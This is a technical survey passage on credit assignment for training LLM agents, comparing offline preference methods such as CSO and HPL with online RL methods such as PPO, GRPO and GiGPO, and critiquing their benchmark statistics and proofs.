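Suppose the refund agent reads the order and the policy, then picks and refunds the wrong item. The PRM should give the choice of item a low score. The stronger model picks the broken item instead, the agent refunds it, and the attempt succeeds. The resulting pair ranks picking the broken item above picking the other one, given this exact history. The pair does not include the two correct lookups.

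When a stronger model suggests a step, letting the agent finish the task itself keeps the training examples within the agent's ability. For example, if the stronger model suggests asking the customer which of two mugs broke, the suggestion counts only if the agent then uses the answer correctly.

The researchers applied CSO to CK-Pro-8B, an 8-billion-parameter agent that browses the web, reads files and runs code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet served as both the stronger model and the PRM. The PRM's scoring prompt gives the most weight to correct code (35%) and relevance to the task (25%).

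### Results on GAIA and XBench

All the trained agents in the table start from the same SFT model. Step-wise DPO uses the same PRM to form pairs at every step, without checking them. The scores are percentages of correct answers, averaged over three runs:

| Model or training | GAIA, 103 text questions | XBench-DeepSearch, 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 35.9 | 23 |
| RFT | 34.9 | 20 |
| ETO | 38.9 | 22 |
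| Step-wise DPO | 38.9 | 25 |
| IPR | 44.6 | 24 |
| CSO | 49.5 | 29 |
| GPT-4.1, for comparison | 45.6 | 27 |

CSO leads SFT by 14 questions on GAIA, but it leads IPR by only five. With 103 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points for one run. Averaging three runs reduces the noise from live web searches, but not the noise from having so few questions. CSO and IPR answered the same questions, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise. But if they disagreed on 25 questions, the standard error of the difference would still be nearly 5 points, about as large as CSO's lead over IPR. CSO also leads on the second benchmark, where it beats step-wise DPO by four tasks.

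CSO also did better over repeated rounds of training. On GAIA's easiest questions, ETO improved at first but had fallen below the SFT agent by the third round. IPR levelled off at 56.4%, while CSO reached 61.5% in round two and stayed there in round three, a difference of only two questions out of 39. The researchers attribute ETO's decline to penalising every step of a failed attempt, which makes the agent unlearn correct behaviour. This explanation fits ETO's earlier decline in ALFWorld, although overfitting to the same tasks could produce the same pattern.

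### What the checks contribute

The researchers removed the PRM and the verification runs in turn:

| Selection of pairs | Number of pairs | GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| PRM and verification | 671 | 49.5 |
| Verification only | 1,967 | 48.5 |
| PRM only | 4,126 | 43.6 |

Training on only the verified pairs, a sixth of the data, produced a better agent. The difference is about six questions, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, but the 3,455 extra pairs clearly did not help. The PRM mainly saved work, since removing it nearly tripled the number of pairs and the agent answered one fewer question correctly.

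According to the paper's summary, CSO needs supervision at only 16% of trajectory steps. This figure matches the share of the PRM's proposals that passed verification (671 of 4,126). Measured against all steps in the failed attempts, the share would be different and probably smaller.

Part of CSO's improvement comes from copying a stronger model. In the main version, the chosen action comes from Claude and the rejected one from the agent. When both came from the agent, CSO scored 42.7% on GAIA. This was 6.8 points above SFT, half the main version's improvement. Weaker teachers also helped less. On the 39 easiest questions, the SFT agent answered 18 correctly. CSO raised this to 21 with GPT-4.1 as the teacher, 22 with the open model Qwen3-235B and 24 with Claude.

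Changing the PRM's thresholds to 0.50 and 0.60 lowered the GAIA score by one question. The paper calls these thresholds tighter and reports slightly fewer candidate steps, but they are looser, because any step that passes the original thresholds also passes the new ones. The paper's explanation therefore cannot be right as written.

The researchers also count the tokens needed to build one round of data, excluding the agent's initial attempts. CSO needs about 168 million, compared with 141 million for step-wise DPO and 212 million for ETO. The comparison is probably biased in CSO's favour. ETO's total includes new expert attempts, although the agent's SFT data already contained many. CSO's entry lists scoring and verification but not the stronger model's five proposals at each step.

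### Is a verified step decisive?

In CSO, a step is critical if an alternative action turns failure into success. But the agent's choices vary from run to run, so a second attempt may succeed for reasons unrelated to the replaced action. Ruling this out would require restoring the same state, keeping the original action and letting the agent continue again. The paper describes no such run. The original action gets one attempt, the failed one, while the alternatives get up to five.

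Suppose a step makes no difference, and the agent succeeds 30% of the time from there whichever action it takes. The chance that at least one of five alternatives succeeds is

$$1-(1-0.3)^5=0.83$$

so CSO would usually call this irrelevant step critical. The risk depends on how often the agent succeeds anyway and how many alternatives it tries:

| Success rate after any action | 3 alternatives | 5 alternatives | 7 alternatives |
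|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 41% | 52% |
| 30% | 66% | 83% | 92% |
| 50% | 88% | 97% | 99% |

In the failed refund attempt, the lookup at step 1 was correct. Suppose the stronger model proposes five equally good lookups with slightly different wording. After each one, the agent picks the right item half the time, so there is a 97% chance that at least one attempt succeeds. If one does, the original lookup would become a rejected action.

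Accidents like this roughly cancel over many tasks when the pairs are drawn from the agent's own successes and failures, but they cannot cancel in CSO, because the rejected action is always the agent's and the chosen action is always the stronger model's.

The PRM offers some protection, because it should score the correct lookup above 0.45, and CSO then never tests an alternative there. The PRM therefore matters more for identifying steps that are actually critical than its small effect on the GAIA score suggests. Verification alone accepted about 1,300 more pairs than the two checks together, and some of these were probably accepted by luck. They seem to have done little harm, perhaps because Claude's actions are usually at least as good as the agent's.

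Running the original action repeatedly would make the test fairer. If the original action and one alternative each get five runs, and the alternative must succeed at least three more times than the original, an irrelevant step with a 30% success rate would pass only 4% of the time. Testing all five alternatives this way would raise that figure to 15% and take 30 runs per step. A developer who cannot do that many runs could first rerun the original action a few times and discard the step if any rerun succeeds.

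Research on diagnosing failed agents faces the same problem. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction alone turns failure into success. This works if everything after the correction is predictable. If the agent's behaviour varies between runs, a lucky rerun can make the first step look decisive even when that step had no error.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) points out that re-running an early step also re-runs every random choice after it, so an irrelevant early step can appear to have an effect. It therefore selects the latest step at which a new decision still improves the chance of success by more than the statistical uncertainty. In the failed refund attempt, restarting from any of the first three steps gives a 50% chance of success, while restarting from the fourth gives none. The rule selects step 3, where the agent chose the wrong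 item.

Sometimes there is no single decisive step. Suppose a refund fails only if the agent misreads the customer's message and also forgets to confirm the item. Correcting either mistake would have saved the attempt, so each looks fully responsible. *Causal Agent Replay* divides the responsibility with Shapley values, which average a step's effect over many combinations of other steps held fixed or rerun. This division matters less for training than for assigning blame, because the agent benefits from learning to avoid both mistakes.

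*MAGMA-GEN* (2026) tests each proposed correction by running it, because a bad result may come from a wrong decision or from a random error in carrying out a correct one. But if the shop's server fails on one refund in ten, a second request will usually succeed even if nothing was wrong with the first. Detecting this requires running the original request repeatedly.

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues for such a control more generally. To show that something in an agent's history caused its behaviour, researchers should restore the same state and continue the same agent with only that part of the history changed. CSO already goes further than methods in which a judge only reads the log, because it carries out the alternative. The paper also describes Who&When Pro, a dataset of 12,326 attempts in which researchers replayed the start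 exactly and then inserted one known error. Researchers could use such data to test how often CSO finds the real mistake, which CSO's benchmark scores do not measure.

### Imitating only the critical steps

*ATLAS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) selects critical steps without building preference pairs. GPT-4o reads expert trajectories and marks at most 30% of the steps as critical, choosing those where the expert made a plan, noticed key information, took an important action or corrected itself. The agent still sees the whole trajectory during SFT, but the loss covers only the marked steps.

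They trained Llama-3.1 8B on ten environments and tested it on those and on four others. The table gives average scores:

| Steps in the loss | Training environments | New environments |
|---|---|---|
| All | 60.5 | 36.2 |
| Critical 30% | 65.9 | 38.4 |
| Random 30% | 59.9 | 38.0 |
| 30% from the steps not marked critical | 56.2 | 29.9 |
| 30% that most surprised the model | 53.2 | 22.1 |

In the training environments, training on critical steps scored 6 points higher than training on random steps. In the new environments, the two scored almost the same, so the small improvement there over training on all steps may come from imitating the expert on fewer steps, regardless of which ones are left out.

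GPT-4o judged which steps were important by reading, without testing alternative actions. Chen and colleagues therefore compared its choices with steps where the value, estimated from five rollouts per step, changed sharply. Agents trained on the two selections scored 78.9 and 78.6 in BabyAI, and both scored 60 in a weather-tool task, so the selections were similarly useful, though they did not necessarily contain the same steps. The rollout method marked only a few steps, because its estimates often jumped straight from 0 to 1.

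In another test, the untrained model took over from the expert just after a critical step. Its score rose from 54.8 to 76.4 in BabyAI and from 18 to 44 in a maze. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model can mostly handle the other steps. But an agent that starts partway through has less left to do. In a fair comparison, the model would also take over after ordinary steps at similar points in the task.

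Imitating critical steps needs no rollouts, which avoids many model calls. Chen and colleagues estimate that valuing every step in 2,000 trajectories of 25 steps would require at least 650,000 calls, even with only one rollout per step. However, the agent sees only what the expert did, so it does not learn which of its own actions to avoid.

### Why compare groups of actions?

Gao and colleagues argue that single actions can be too small a unit. In their example, an agent fetching an apple must walk to the fridge, open it and take the apple, and each action is of little use without the others.

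This argument needs qualifying because the value of an action already includes what happens later. Opening the fridge has a high value if the agent will then take the apple. The problem arises when the agent tends to make mistakes after a good action. In the two-mug example, guessing scored higher than asking in rollouts because the SFT agent often misread the customer's answer.

Comparing groups of actions can correct this. Suppose the expert's group is asking the customer and then picking the mug they name. Only the refund remains, so rollouts from there almost always succeed. The agent's group might be guessing and then refunding, which succeeds half the time. The comparison now favours asking, and training also teaches the agent to use the answer.

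Comparing groups of actions also has a statistical advantage. Five rollouts give equally noisy estimates after a group and after a single action, but the success rates of two groups can differ more. If two single actions lead to success rates of 60% and 40%, five rollouts from each rank them correctly 63% of the time. If two groups lead to 80% and 20%, this rises to 97%.

Every action within a group still gets the same weight, so the weakness of whole-trajectory training remains on a smaller scale.

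### How hierarchical preference learning works

HPL, which Gao and colleagues presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, starts with SFT on expert trajectories from GPT-4o. It then builds and uses the groups as follows:

1. Divide each expert trajectory into groups of consecutive actions.
2. Restore the state at the start of each group, and let the frozen SFT agent take the same number of actions.
3. Run five rollouts with the SFT agent from the end of each group, and use the average result as the group's score.
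4. Sort the pairs by length and by the difference in score.
5. Train on easy pairs first and add harder ones in two later phases.

Gao and colleagues tried four ways to divide a trajectory. The two simplest used three equal parts and blocks of three actions. The third started a new group wherever the SFT agent was especially uncertain about its next action. In the fourth, which they call semantic, GPT-4o divided the trajectory by sub-task. For example, it might divide the refund task into finding out what the customer is owed and then paying it.

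The group loss is the usual DPO loss, with the log-ratios added up over each group $G$. If transitions are deterministic, the telescoping sum for whole attempts also works for a part of one:

$$\beta\sum_{t\in G}\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=V(s_{\mathrm{end}})-V(s_{\mathrm{start}})$$

Both groups start in the same state, so the loss compares the values of the states in which they end. The rollouts estimate roughly these values, although they use the SFT agent instead of the best policy. The formula allows groups of different lengths, but equal length is a sensible precaution, since models collapsed when Ma and colleagues trained them on rejected parts with more turns than the chosen ones.

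The first training phase uses only short groups with score differences of about 0.7 or more. In ALFWorld, a short group has up to three actions. The second phase adds medium-length groups with large differences and short groups with medium ones, and the third uses all the groups. Gao and colleagues compare this curriculum to how people learn simple skills before complex ones.

Another benefit of this order is that the pairs with large score differences, which come first, have the most reliable labels. If two groups each lead to success half the time, five rollouts per group will put the expert's group ahead by at least 0.8 in only 1% of cases. The first phase therefore contains few pairs whose labels are due to chance, and the last phase contains many more.

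The full objective adds four losses with equal weight: SFT, DPO on whole trajectories, DPO on continuations as in IPR, and DPO on groups.

### Results with groups

The table shows averages over three random seeds for Qwen2.5 7B. The last column averages six scores: success on seen and unseen ALFWorld tasks, and reward and success rate on both WebShop and InterCode-SQL.

| Training | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen | WebShop reward | InterCode-SQL reward | Average |
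|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 67.6 | 73.6 | 60.6 | 66.7 | 60.9 |
| ETO | 72.6 | 77.9 | 61.9 | 68.3 | 63.5 |
| IPR | 73.1 | 78.1 | 62.0 | 68.9 | 63.8 |
| HPL, three equal parts | 78.3 | 78.9 | 62.1 | 69.6 | 65.2 |
| HPL, blocks of three | 85.7 | 78.6 | 62.0 | 69.4 | 66.3 |
| HPL, uncertainty | 83.1 | 83.3 | 62.8 | 69.2 | 66.9 |
| HPL, semantic | 82.6 | 84.1 | 63.0 | 70.4 | 67.3 |

IPR's step-level comparisons raised the average here only 0.3 points above ETO's, although they need about 25 times as many model calls as ETO in ALFWorld. By contrast, IPR clearly outperformed ETO in the original experiments and in the GAIA comparison.

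HPL's best version scored 3.5 points above IPR, and about three quarters of that lead came from ALFWorld. On WebShop and InterCode-SQL, the semantic version led IPR by only 1 to 1.5 points. ALFWorld tasks have clear sub-tasks and allow 30 turns, against 10 in the other two environments. In one example, the agent had to put a cool mug in a cabinet. The IPR agent moved a mug from one cabinet to another without cooling it, while the HPL agent used the fridge first.

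Having groups seems to matter more than how the trajectory is divided. The semantic and uncertainty versions differed by less than the variation between seeds. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the semantic version again did best at 59.4, but dividing the trajectory into three equal parts came second at 58.5, ahead of the blocks-of-three and uncertainty versions. ETO scored 55.4 and IPR 55.5.

Gao and colleagues also removed parts of the curriculum. These results come without error bars:

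| HPL training | Average, 1.5B model | Average, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Full curriculum | 58.7 | 67.8 |
| Difficulty only | 58.3 | 66.9 |
| Length only | 57.5 | 66.7 |
| No curriculum | 57.6 | 65.3 |

For the 7B model, adding groups without a curriculum raised the average by about 1.5 points over IPR, and the curriculum added another 2.5. For the smaller model, the gains were 2.1 points from groups and 1.2 from the curriculum. The easy pairs stay in the data throughout, so the agent trains on them more often than on the hard ones, which could explain part of the curriculum's effect.

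When Gao and colleagues removed HPL's three DPO losses one at a time, removing the group loss hurt performance most on every benchmark. In ALFWorld, the group-level data took about 220,000 model calls, compared with 750,000 for the step-level data and 30,000 for whole trajectories, or about a million in total. This suggests that dropping the step-level data would avoid about three quarters of the calls and hurt performance less than dropping the group-level data.

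### HPL's bias-variance proposition

Gao and colleagues support groups with a proposition about bias and variance. It states that, for a suitable group length $k$, the group loss adds a bias of at most $\epsilon$ while having a much lower variance than the other two losses. The prescribed length, rounded up to a whole number of steps, is

$$k=\frac{1}{\ln(1/\gamma)}\,\ln\frac{2\beta R_{\max}}{\epsilon\,(1-\gamma)}$$

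where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\epsilon=0.1$, $\beta=0.1$ and $R_{\max}=1$, this gives 528 steps. With the $\beta$ of 0.3 used in the experiments, it gives 637. The longest attempts in the experiments have 30 steps, and a group cannot be longer than the attempt it comes from.

For realistic groups, the guarantee says almost nothing. The proof bounds the bias by

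$$\frac{2\beta R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\gamma^k$$

which is 19.4 for three-step groups and $\beta=0.1$. The loss itself is only 0.693 when training starts. A smaller $\gamma$ would help: at about 0.59, the formula prescribes three steps. But a reward ten steps away would then count for only 0.5% of its size, although all the benchmarks give their reward at the end, and Gao and colleagues themselves describe $\gamma$ as close to 1.

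The bound is so large because of a gap in the proof. The appendix defines a group's return as the rewards inside it plus the value $V^*$ of the state in which it ends, but the derivation of the bias omits $V^*$ and treats everything after the group as lost. With a single reward at the end of the task, almost every group would then have a return of zero. Including $V^*$ would remove this loss. The remaining error would come from estimating $V^*$ with five rollouts by an imperfect agent, which the proposition does not account for.

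The variance argument has problems too. It assumes that groups from the same attempt are independent, although they share a task and a history. With $N$ attempts of $T$ steps, each attempt yields about $T/k$ groups, so the variance of the average group loss is proportional to $k/(NT)$. The appendix's upper bound for step-level pairs is proportional to $1/(NT)$, which is smaller. For groups to have the claimed advantage over steps, a constant in the proof would have to grow with $T$, but according to the proof it does not. The experiments are therefore better evidence for groups than the proposition is.

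### Matching steps from separate attempts

CSO and HPL both need to restore an earlier state and continue from it. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, from September 2026, avoids this by matching steps from two attempts at the same task. The current agent attempts each question four times. The method pairs each step of the best attempt with the most similar step of the worst, keeping the steps in order. Two steps count as similar if they have the same action, the same tool and overlapping words in the agent's memory.

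If $A$ is the set of matched steps, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{(i,j)\in A}\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[h_\theta(s_i^+,a_i^+)-h_\theta(s_j^-,a_j^-)\big]\Big)$$

The plus sign marks the better attempt and the minus sign the worse one. Training combines this loss with the ordinary DPO loss on whole attempts.

The states in a matched pair are similar but not identical, so their normalising terms do not cancel. Under the best policy, $\beta$ times each log-ratio is the action's advantage in its own state, so the loss would make sense if the labels were based on which action had the higher advantage. But they are based on the results of the two attempts, so a correct lookup in the worse attempt is labelled as the rejected action.

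Matching does not identify the decisive step at the start of training either, because all the log-ratios are zero and every matched pair has the same weight. If each step has one partner, the update is the same as for whole-trajectory DPO, divided by the number of pairs. The losses differ only later, because each matched pair loses influence as the agent learns to separate the pair's two actions. The full method strengthens this effect by giving extra weight to pairs that the agent still gets wrong.

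The similarity rule also tends to select pairs that provide little training signal. When both attempts contain the same lookup, the rule matches the two lookups, and their updates mostly cancel. This is harmless, and in the refund example the choice of item remains as a useful comparison. In longer attempts that take different routes, the matched steps may be largely unrelated.

The reported improvement is nevertheless large. With a Qwen2.5 7B model, whole-trajectory DPO scored 21.3% on GAIA. Adding matched steps raised this to 36.2%, and the extra weight on difficult pairs raised it to 41.7%. These figures are not comparable with CSO's, because the agents used different tools and models. The scores also depend heavily on the settings, and halving the weight of the matched-step loss reduced the full method's score to 26.8%. The results have no error bars.

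The method collects new attempts from the current agent throughout training, so it is not offline. But the matching needs no further runs, so a developer could apply it to a shop's stored refund attempts.

Choosing the better attempt requires care. The method subtracts up to 0.05 from an attempt's score for tool calls and up to another 0.05 for length. If two refund agents both succeed but only one reads the shop's policy, the attempt that skips the policy has fewer calls and fewer steps, so it would score higher and the method would train the agent to skip the check.

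## How online training assigns credit

An online agent makes new attempts throughout training, so its data always include its current mistakes. However, each attempt still gets only one score. When the refund agent fails, it is as hard to tell which of the four steps caused the failure from a new attempt as from a stored one. Online methods differ mainly in how they turn the final score into a weight for each action.

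### PPO and its value estimate

These methods all raise or lower the probability of each action in proportion to a weight $A_t$:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right]$$

The ideal weight is the action's advantage, which is its credit. Nobody can observe it directly, so each method needs an estimate.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a second model, the critic, to predict the final reward from each state. The estimate depends on how the critic's prediction $V_\phi$ changes from step to step:

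$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V_\phi(s_{t+1})-V_\phi(s_t),\qquad \hat A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, usually zero until the end, and the prediction after the last step is zero. The setting $\lambda$ controls how much later changes count towards earlier actions. With an exact critic and $\gamma=1$, a successful refund attempt gets these weights:

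| Setting | 1. Looks up order | 2. Reads policy | 3. Picks right item | 4. Issues refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |
| λ = 0.8 | +0.32 | +0.4 | +0.5 | 0 |
| λ = 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |

The first row matches the true credits, but with $\lambda=0$ every error in the critic's predictions directly affects the weights. With $\lambda=1$, the later predictions cancel, and the weight is the final reward minus the prediction at that step. The lookup then gets +0.5 in a successful attempt and −0.5 in a failed one, which average to zero only over many attempts.

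PPO also limits how far one batch of attempts can move the policy. If $\rho_t$ is an action's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the agent took it, PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)$$

With $\epsilon=0.2$, a good action that the agent took half the time gets no further encouragement from this batch once its probability passes 0.6.

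### GRPO

Training a critic of similar size to the agent takes a lot of memory. GRPO does without one. It lets the agent attempt the same task several times and compares the final rewards:

$$A_i=\frac{R(\tau_i)-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

If four attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The successful attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failed attempt gets −0.58. (Versions that use the sample standard deviation give +1.5 and −0.5.) GRPO assigns an attempt's advantage to every step in it, so a correct lookup in a failed attempt gets the same −0.58 as the step that chose the wrong item.

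As in DPO, the updates cancel for a step that every attempt shares (1.73 is about three times 0.58), and chance differences average out over many comparisons. But each new group requires new attempts.

GRPO also scores every step relative to the agent's chance of success at the start of the task. Once the refund agent has picked the right item, success is certain, yet issuing the refund still gets an advantage of +1.73.

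The agent learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same reward, because every advantage is zero. With groups of eight, all the attempts succeed in 43% of groups if the agent's success rate is 90%, and all fail in 66% of groups if its success rate is 5%. So GRPO wastes many attempts on tasks that are too easy or too hard.

### Comparing actions at recurring states

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces GiGPO, which runs a group of attempts as GRPO does, then searches for identical "anchor states" across them. An anchor state is what the environment currently shows, such as a page of search results, and not the agent's full history. For each anchor state, GiGPO compares the discounted rewards that followed the actions the agent took there. It adds the resulting step advantage to GRPO's advantage for the whole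 attempt, and needs no extra attempts.

In an example from WebShop, one attempt opens the wrong product from a results page, goes back, opens the right one and buys it. Another clicks through to the next page and fails. With $\gamma=0.95$, and ignoring the division by the standard deviation, the three actions on the results page compare as follows:

| Action on the results page | Discounted reward | Step advantage |
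|---|---|---|
| Opens the right product | 0.95 | +0.35 |
| Opens the wrong product | 0.86 | +0.25 |
| Clicks "next page" | 0 | −0.60 |

The order is right, but the wrong product still gets a positive advantage because the agent later recovered.

With Qwen2.5 7B, GiGPO raised success on ALFWorld from GRPO's 77.6% to 90.8%. With the 1.5B model, it went from 72.8% to 86.7%.

GiGPO treats actions taken on the same page as comparable, whatever the agent did before. This assumption can fail when the agent's history matters. For example, an order page looks the same before and after the agent reads the refund policy, but the best next action may differ. *Contextual Credit Policy Optimization* (Han, Zeng et al., 2026) tested the assumption by giving more weight to matches with similar histories. Returning to equal weights reduced a 1.5B model's success by 3.7 points on ALFWorld and 2.6 on WebShop.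 The assumption therefore lowers performance, but by much less than GiGPO's gain over GRPO.

Their method also excludes comparisons between two visits to the same page within one attempt, which GiGPO allows. Including them lowered success by 6.3 points on ALFWorld and 19.0 on WebShop. Two visits in one attempt share an ending, so the comparison mostly reflects which came later.

A more serious limit is that free text rarely repeats exactly. *STAPO* (2026) groups free-text observations by similarity instead, which risks merging two customer messages that differ only in the item they name. Liu and colleagues think GiGPO cannot be applied to the open-ended conversations in SOTOPIA.

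### Mixing step and whole-attempt credit

GiGPO combines its two signals in the same proportion at every step. GACA, the method in *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), relies more on the step signal where the agent was less sure what to write. Let $H_t$ be the average negative log-probability of the tokens in the agent's response at step $t$, and $\bar H$ the average of $H_t$ over the attempt. The step advantage gets the weight

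$$w_t=\min\left(0.5+0.25\,\frac{H_t}{\bar H},\ 1\right)$$

and the whole-attempt advantage gets the rest. Suppose $H_t$ is 0.5 when the refund agent picks an item and 0.1 at the other three steps. The step advantage then has a weight of 1 for the choice of item and 0.625 elsewhere.

The researchers compared GACA with fixed mixtures on ALFWorld, using a 1.5B model:

| Weight on the step advantage | Success |
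|---|---|
| 0 | 85.9% |
| 0.5 | 93.1% |
| 0.75 | 92.4% |
| 1 | 84.6% |
| Set by uncertainty (GACA) | 96.9% |
| GACA's weights, shuffled within each attempt | 88.5% |

Mixing the two signals clearly beats using either alone, but the evidence for varying the mixture is weaker. GACA's lead over the best fixed weight amounts to about five of the 128 test tasks, and the averages come from evaluating one trained model repeatedly, not from repeating the training. Training with shuffled weights, which average about 0.75, scored 3.9 points below training with a fixed weight of 0.75. Random weights may harm performance, or scores may vary between training runs by about as much as GACA's lead.

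Uncertainty is also an imperfect sign of importance. When the researchers sampled new responses at 64 states, two responses contained different actions 18% of the time at the more uncertain states and 10% at the others. But different actions can be equally good, and $H_t$ also covers the agent's reasoning, where many wordings would work.

### One value estimate per turn

Another group of methods keeps PPO's critic but changes the unit it works on from tokens to steps. PPO usually treats each token as a separate action, so the discount applies once per token. A WebShop attempt may contain 250 tokens of actions but only four or five steps. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 250 tokens away is discounted to 8% of its value, while a reward four steps away keeps 96%.

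*CAPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes the critic's prediction just before each action and gives the whole action one advantage. It also clips the change in the whole action's probability, adjusted for the action's length, whereas PPO clips each token separately. The table gives success rates for Qwen3 4B, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | ALFWorld, seen | WebShop | HotpotQA |
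|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 76.4% | 46.0% | 56.8% |
| GRPO | 81.4% | 44.2% | 56.6% |
| GiGPO | 88.6% | 50.0% | 58.1% |
| CAPO | 92.9% | 58.2% | 64.1% |

Much of the benefit of action-level credit seems to come from applying the discount once per step rather than once per token. With $\gamma=0.99$, action-level credit scored 78.1 on WebShop's graded reward and token-level credit scored 71.9. Without discounting, the scores were 74.8 and 73.7. CAPO also uses $\lambda=1$, so the lookups in a successful refund attempt would still share the credit for picking the right item.

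Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, measured where a critic's predictions change within an attempt. Across 2,048 attempts by a search agent, differences between turns made up a median of 89.5% of the variation. This makes sense because new observations arrive only between turns, but the result does not show that the predictions were accurate.

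Their method, MPO, first gives each turn an advantage $A_t^{\mathrm{turn}}$, with $\lambda=0.8$, and then adjusts it for each token $i$:

$$A_{t,i}=A_t^{\mathrm{turn}}+\beta_{\mathrm{tok}}\big(A_{t,i}^{\mathrm{local}}-\bar A_t^{\mathrm{local}}\big)$$

The local term uses the critic's predictions within the turn. Subtracting the term's average keeps the turn's mean advantage unchanged, so the adjustment only moves credit between tokens in that turn. The table shows the percentage of tasks that a 4B model solved in one attempt. BrowseComp-Plus is a set of difficult research questions.

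| Training | BrowseComp-Plus | GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.3% | 33.9% |
| PPO | 40.9% | 31.7% |
| MPO, same credit for every token in a turn | 41.8% | 34.2% |
| MPO | 48.1% | 39.5% |

With a 30-billion-parameter model, MPO scored 50.3% on BrowseComp-Plus, against 45.2% for PPO and 41.8% for GRPO.

Giving every token in a turn the same credit, as CAPO does, added only about one point to PPO's score on BrowseComp-Plus. Most of MPO's lead came from giving different credit to tokens within a turn. The two papers therefore suggest different causes of improvement, and neither tests the other's method. Ren and colleagues ran each ablation only once.

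### Hindsight

Credit can also be worked out backwards from success. If the reward is 1 or 0, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(a\mid s,\text{success})}{\pi(a\mid s)}=\frac{P(\text{success}\mid s,a)}{P(\text{success}\mid s)}=\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}$$

The refund agent picks the right item in half of all attempts but in every successful one, so the ratio for picking it is 2. The agent looks up the order in every attempt, so the ratio for the lookup is 1.

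*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates this ratio with the agent's own language model. Its method, HCAPO, adds the successful final state to the prompt and measures the probability the model now assigns to each action the agent took. HCAPO multiplies the discounted final reward by the estimated ratio and adds the normalised result to GRPO's advantage. Rescoring the actions requires no text generation and takes about 8% of training time.

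However, HCAPO divides by the average hindsight score over the attempt, not by the action's original probability. Tan and colleagues call the original probability intractable, although it is available from the attempt for any action the agent took, and PPO uses it for clipping. Suppose the refund agent's routine steps each have a probability of 0.99 with or without hindsight, while hindsight raises the probability of choosing the right item from 0.5 to 0.9. The exact ratio is 1 for the routine steps and 1.8 for the item. HCAPO's ratios are 1.02 and 0.93, so the decisive step gets the lowest ratio.

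With Qwen2.5 7B, HCAPO scored 91.4% on ALFWorld, compared with 77.6% for GRPO and 90.8% for GiGPO. On WebShop, it scored 73.8%, compared with 66.1% for GRPO. Tan and colleagues list GiGPO's WebShop score as 72.8%, but the GACA paper lists it as 75.2%, and both quote the original GiGPO paper. HCAPO's lead over GiGPO is therefore doubtful. Part of its gain over GRPO may come from discounting, which favours quick successes. Its WebShop attempts averaged about 5.8 steps, compared with 7.8 for GRPO.

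### DPO inside online training

Online Process Reward Learning, from Liu and colleagues, uses the many-turn DPO loss to produce step rewards during online training. Each round has four steps:

1. The current agent makes several attempts at each task.
2. A rule or a judge sorts the attempts into better and worse ones, which form preference pairs.
3. A second language model, $\pi_\phi$, takes one training step on these pairs with the trajectory DPO loss, using the current agent as the reference policy.
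4. Each action gets a step reward, and the agent takes one training step.

The step reward is the second model's log-ratio:

$$r_\phi(s_t,a_t)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The method normalises these rewards across all steps in the group and adds the result to the usual advantage for the whole attempt. The second model is therefore a process reward model that needs no step labels.

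If $\pi_\phi$ fully minimised the loss in a deterministic environment, the step rewards would equal the step credits derived for offline training. One training step per round is far from enough to fully minimise the loss, but the preference pairs continue to come from the current agent.

Liu and colleagues prove that the step rewards do not change which policy is best if the loss is minimised exactly. The proof, like the offline derivation, holds only for deterministic transitions, so it does not cover SOTOPIA's conversations.

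The table shows success rates for 7B models over three training runs. VisualSokoban is a puzzle in which the agent sees a picture and pushes boxes onto targets. RLOO is a method related to GRPO that compares each attempt with the average of the others. The researchers started with RLOO and added step rewards.

| Training | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 77.4% | 86.3% |
| GRPO | 80.1% | 85.6% |
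| GiGPO | 84.1% | 85.9% |
| Online Process Reward Learning | 86.5% | 91.7% |

In SOTOPIA, scores rose by 0.14 and 0.48 points on a ten-point scale, which the paper reports as gains of 14% and 48%. The larger gain, from 6.68 to 7.16, is about 7%.

Results also depend on how the rewards are used in training. In single runs on WebShop, adding the step rewards to the outcome reward before computing advantages gave 81.3%, while computing a separate advantage for each and then adding the two gave 89.1%. Rewarding single tokens gave 82.0%, which supports rewarding whole actions instead.

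### How far the benchmarks can be trusted

Most of the evidence for GiGPO, HCAPO and GACA comes from ALFWorld and WebShop, with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, which are small by the standards of late 2026. Han and colleagues found that Gemini 3.8 Flash solves 96.4% of ALFWorld tasks with prompting alone. A credit-assignment method that brings a 1.5B model to that level may add little to a model that already performs that well. Gemini succeeds on only 49.2% of WebShop tasks, which leaves more room for improvement.

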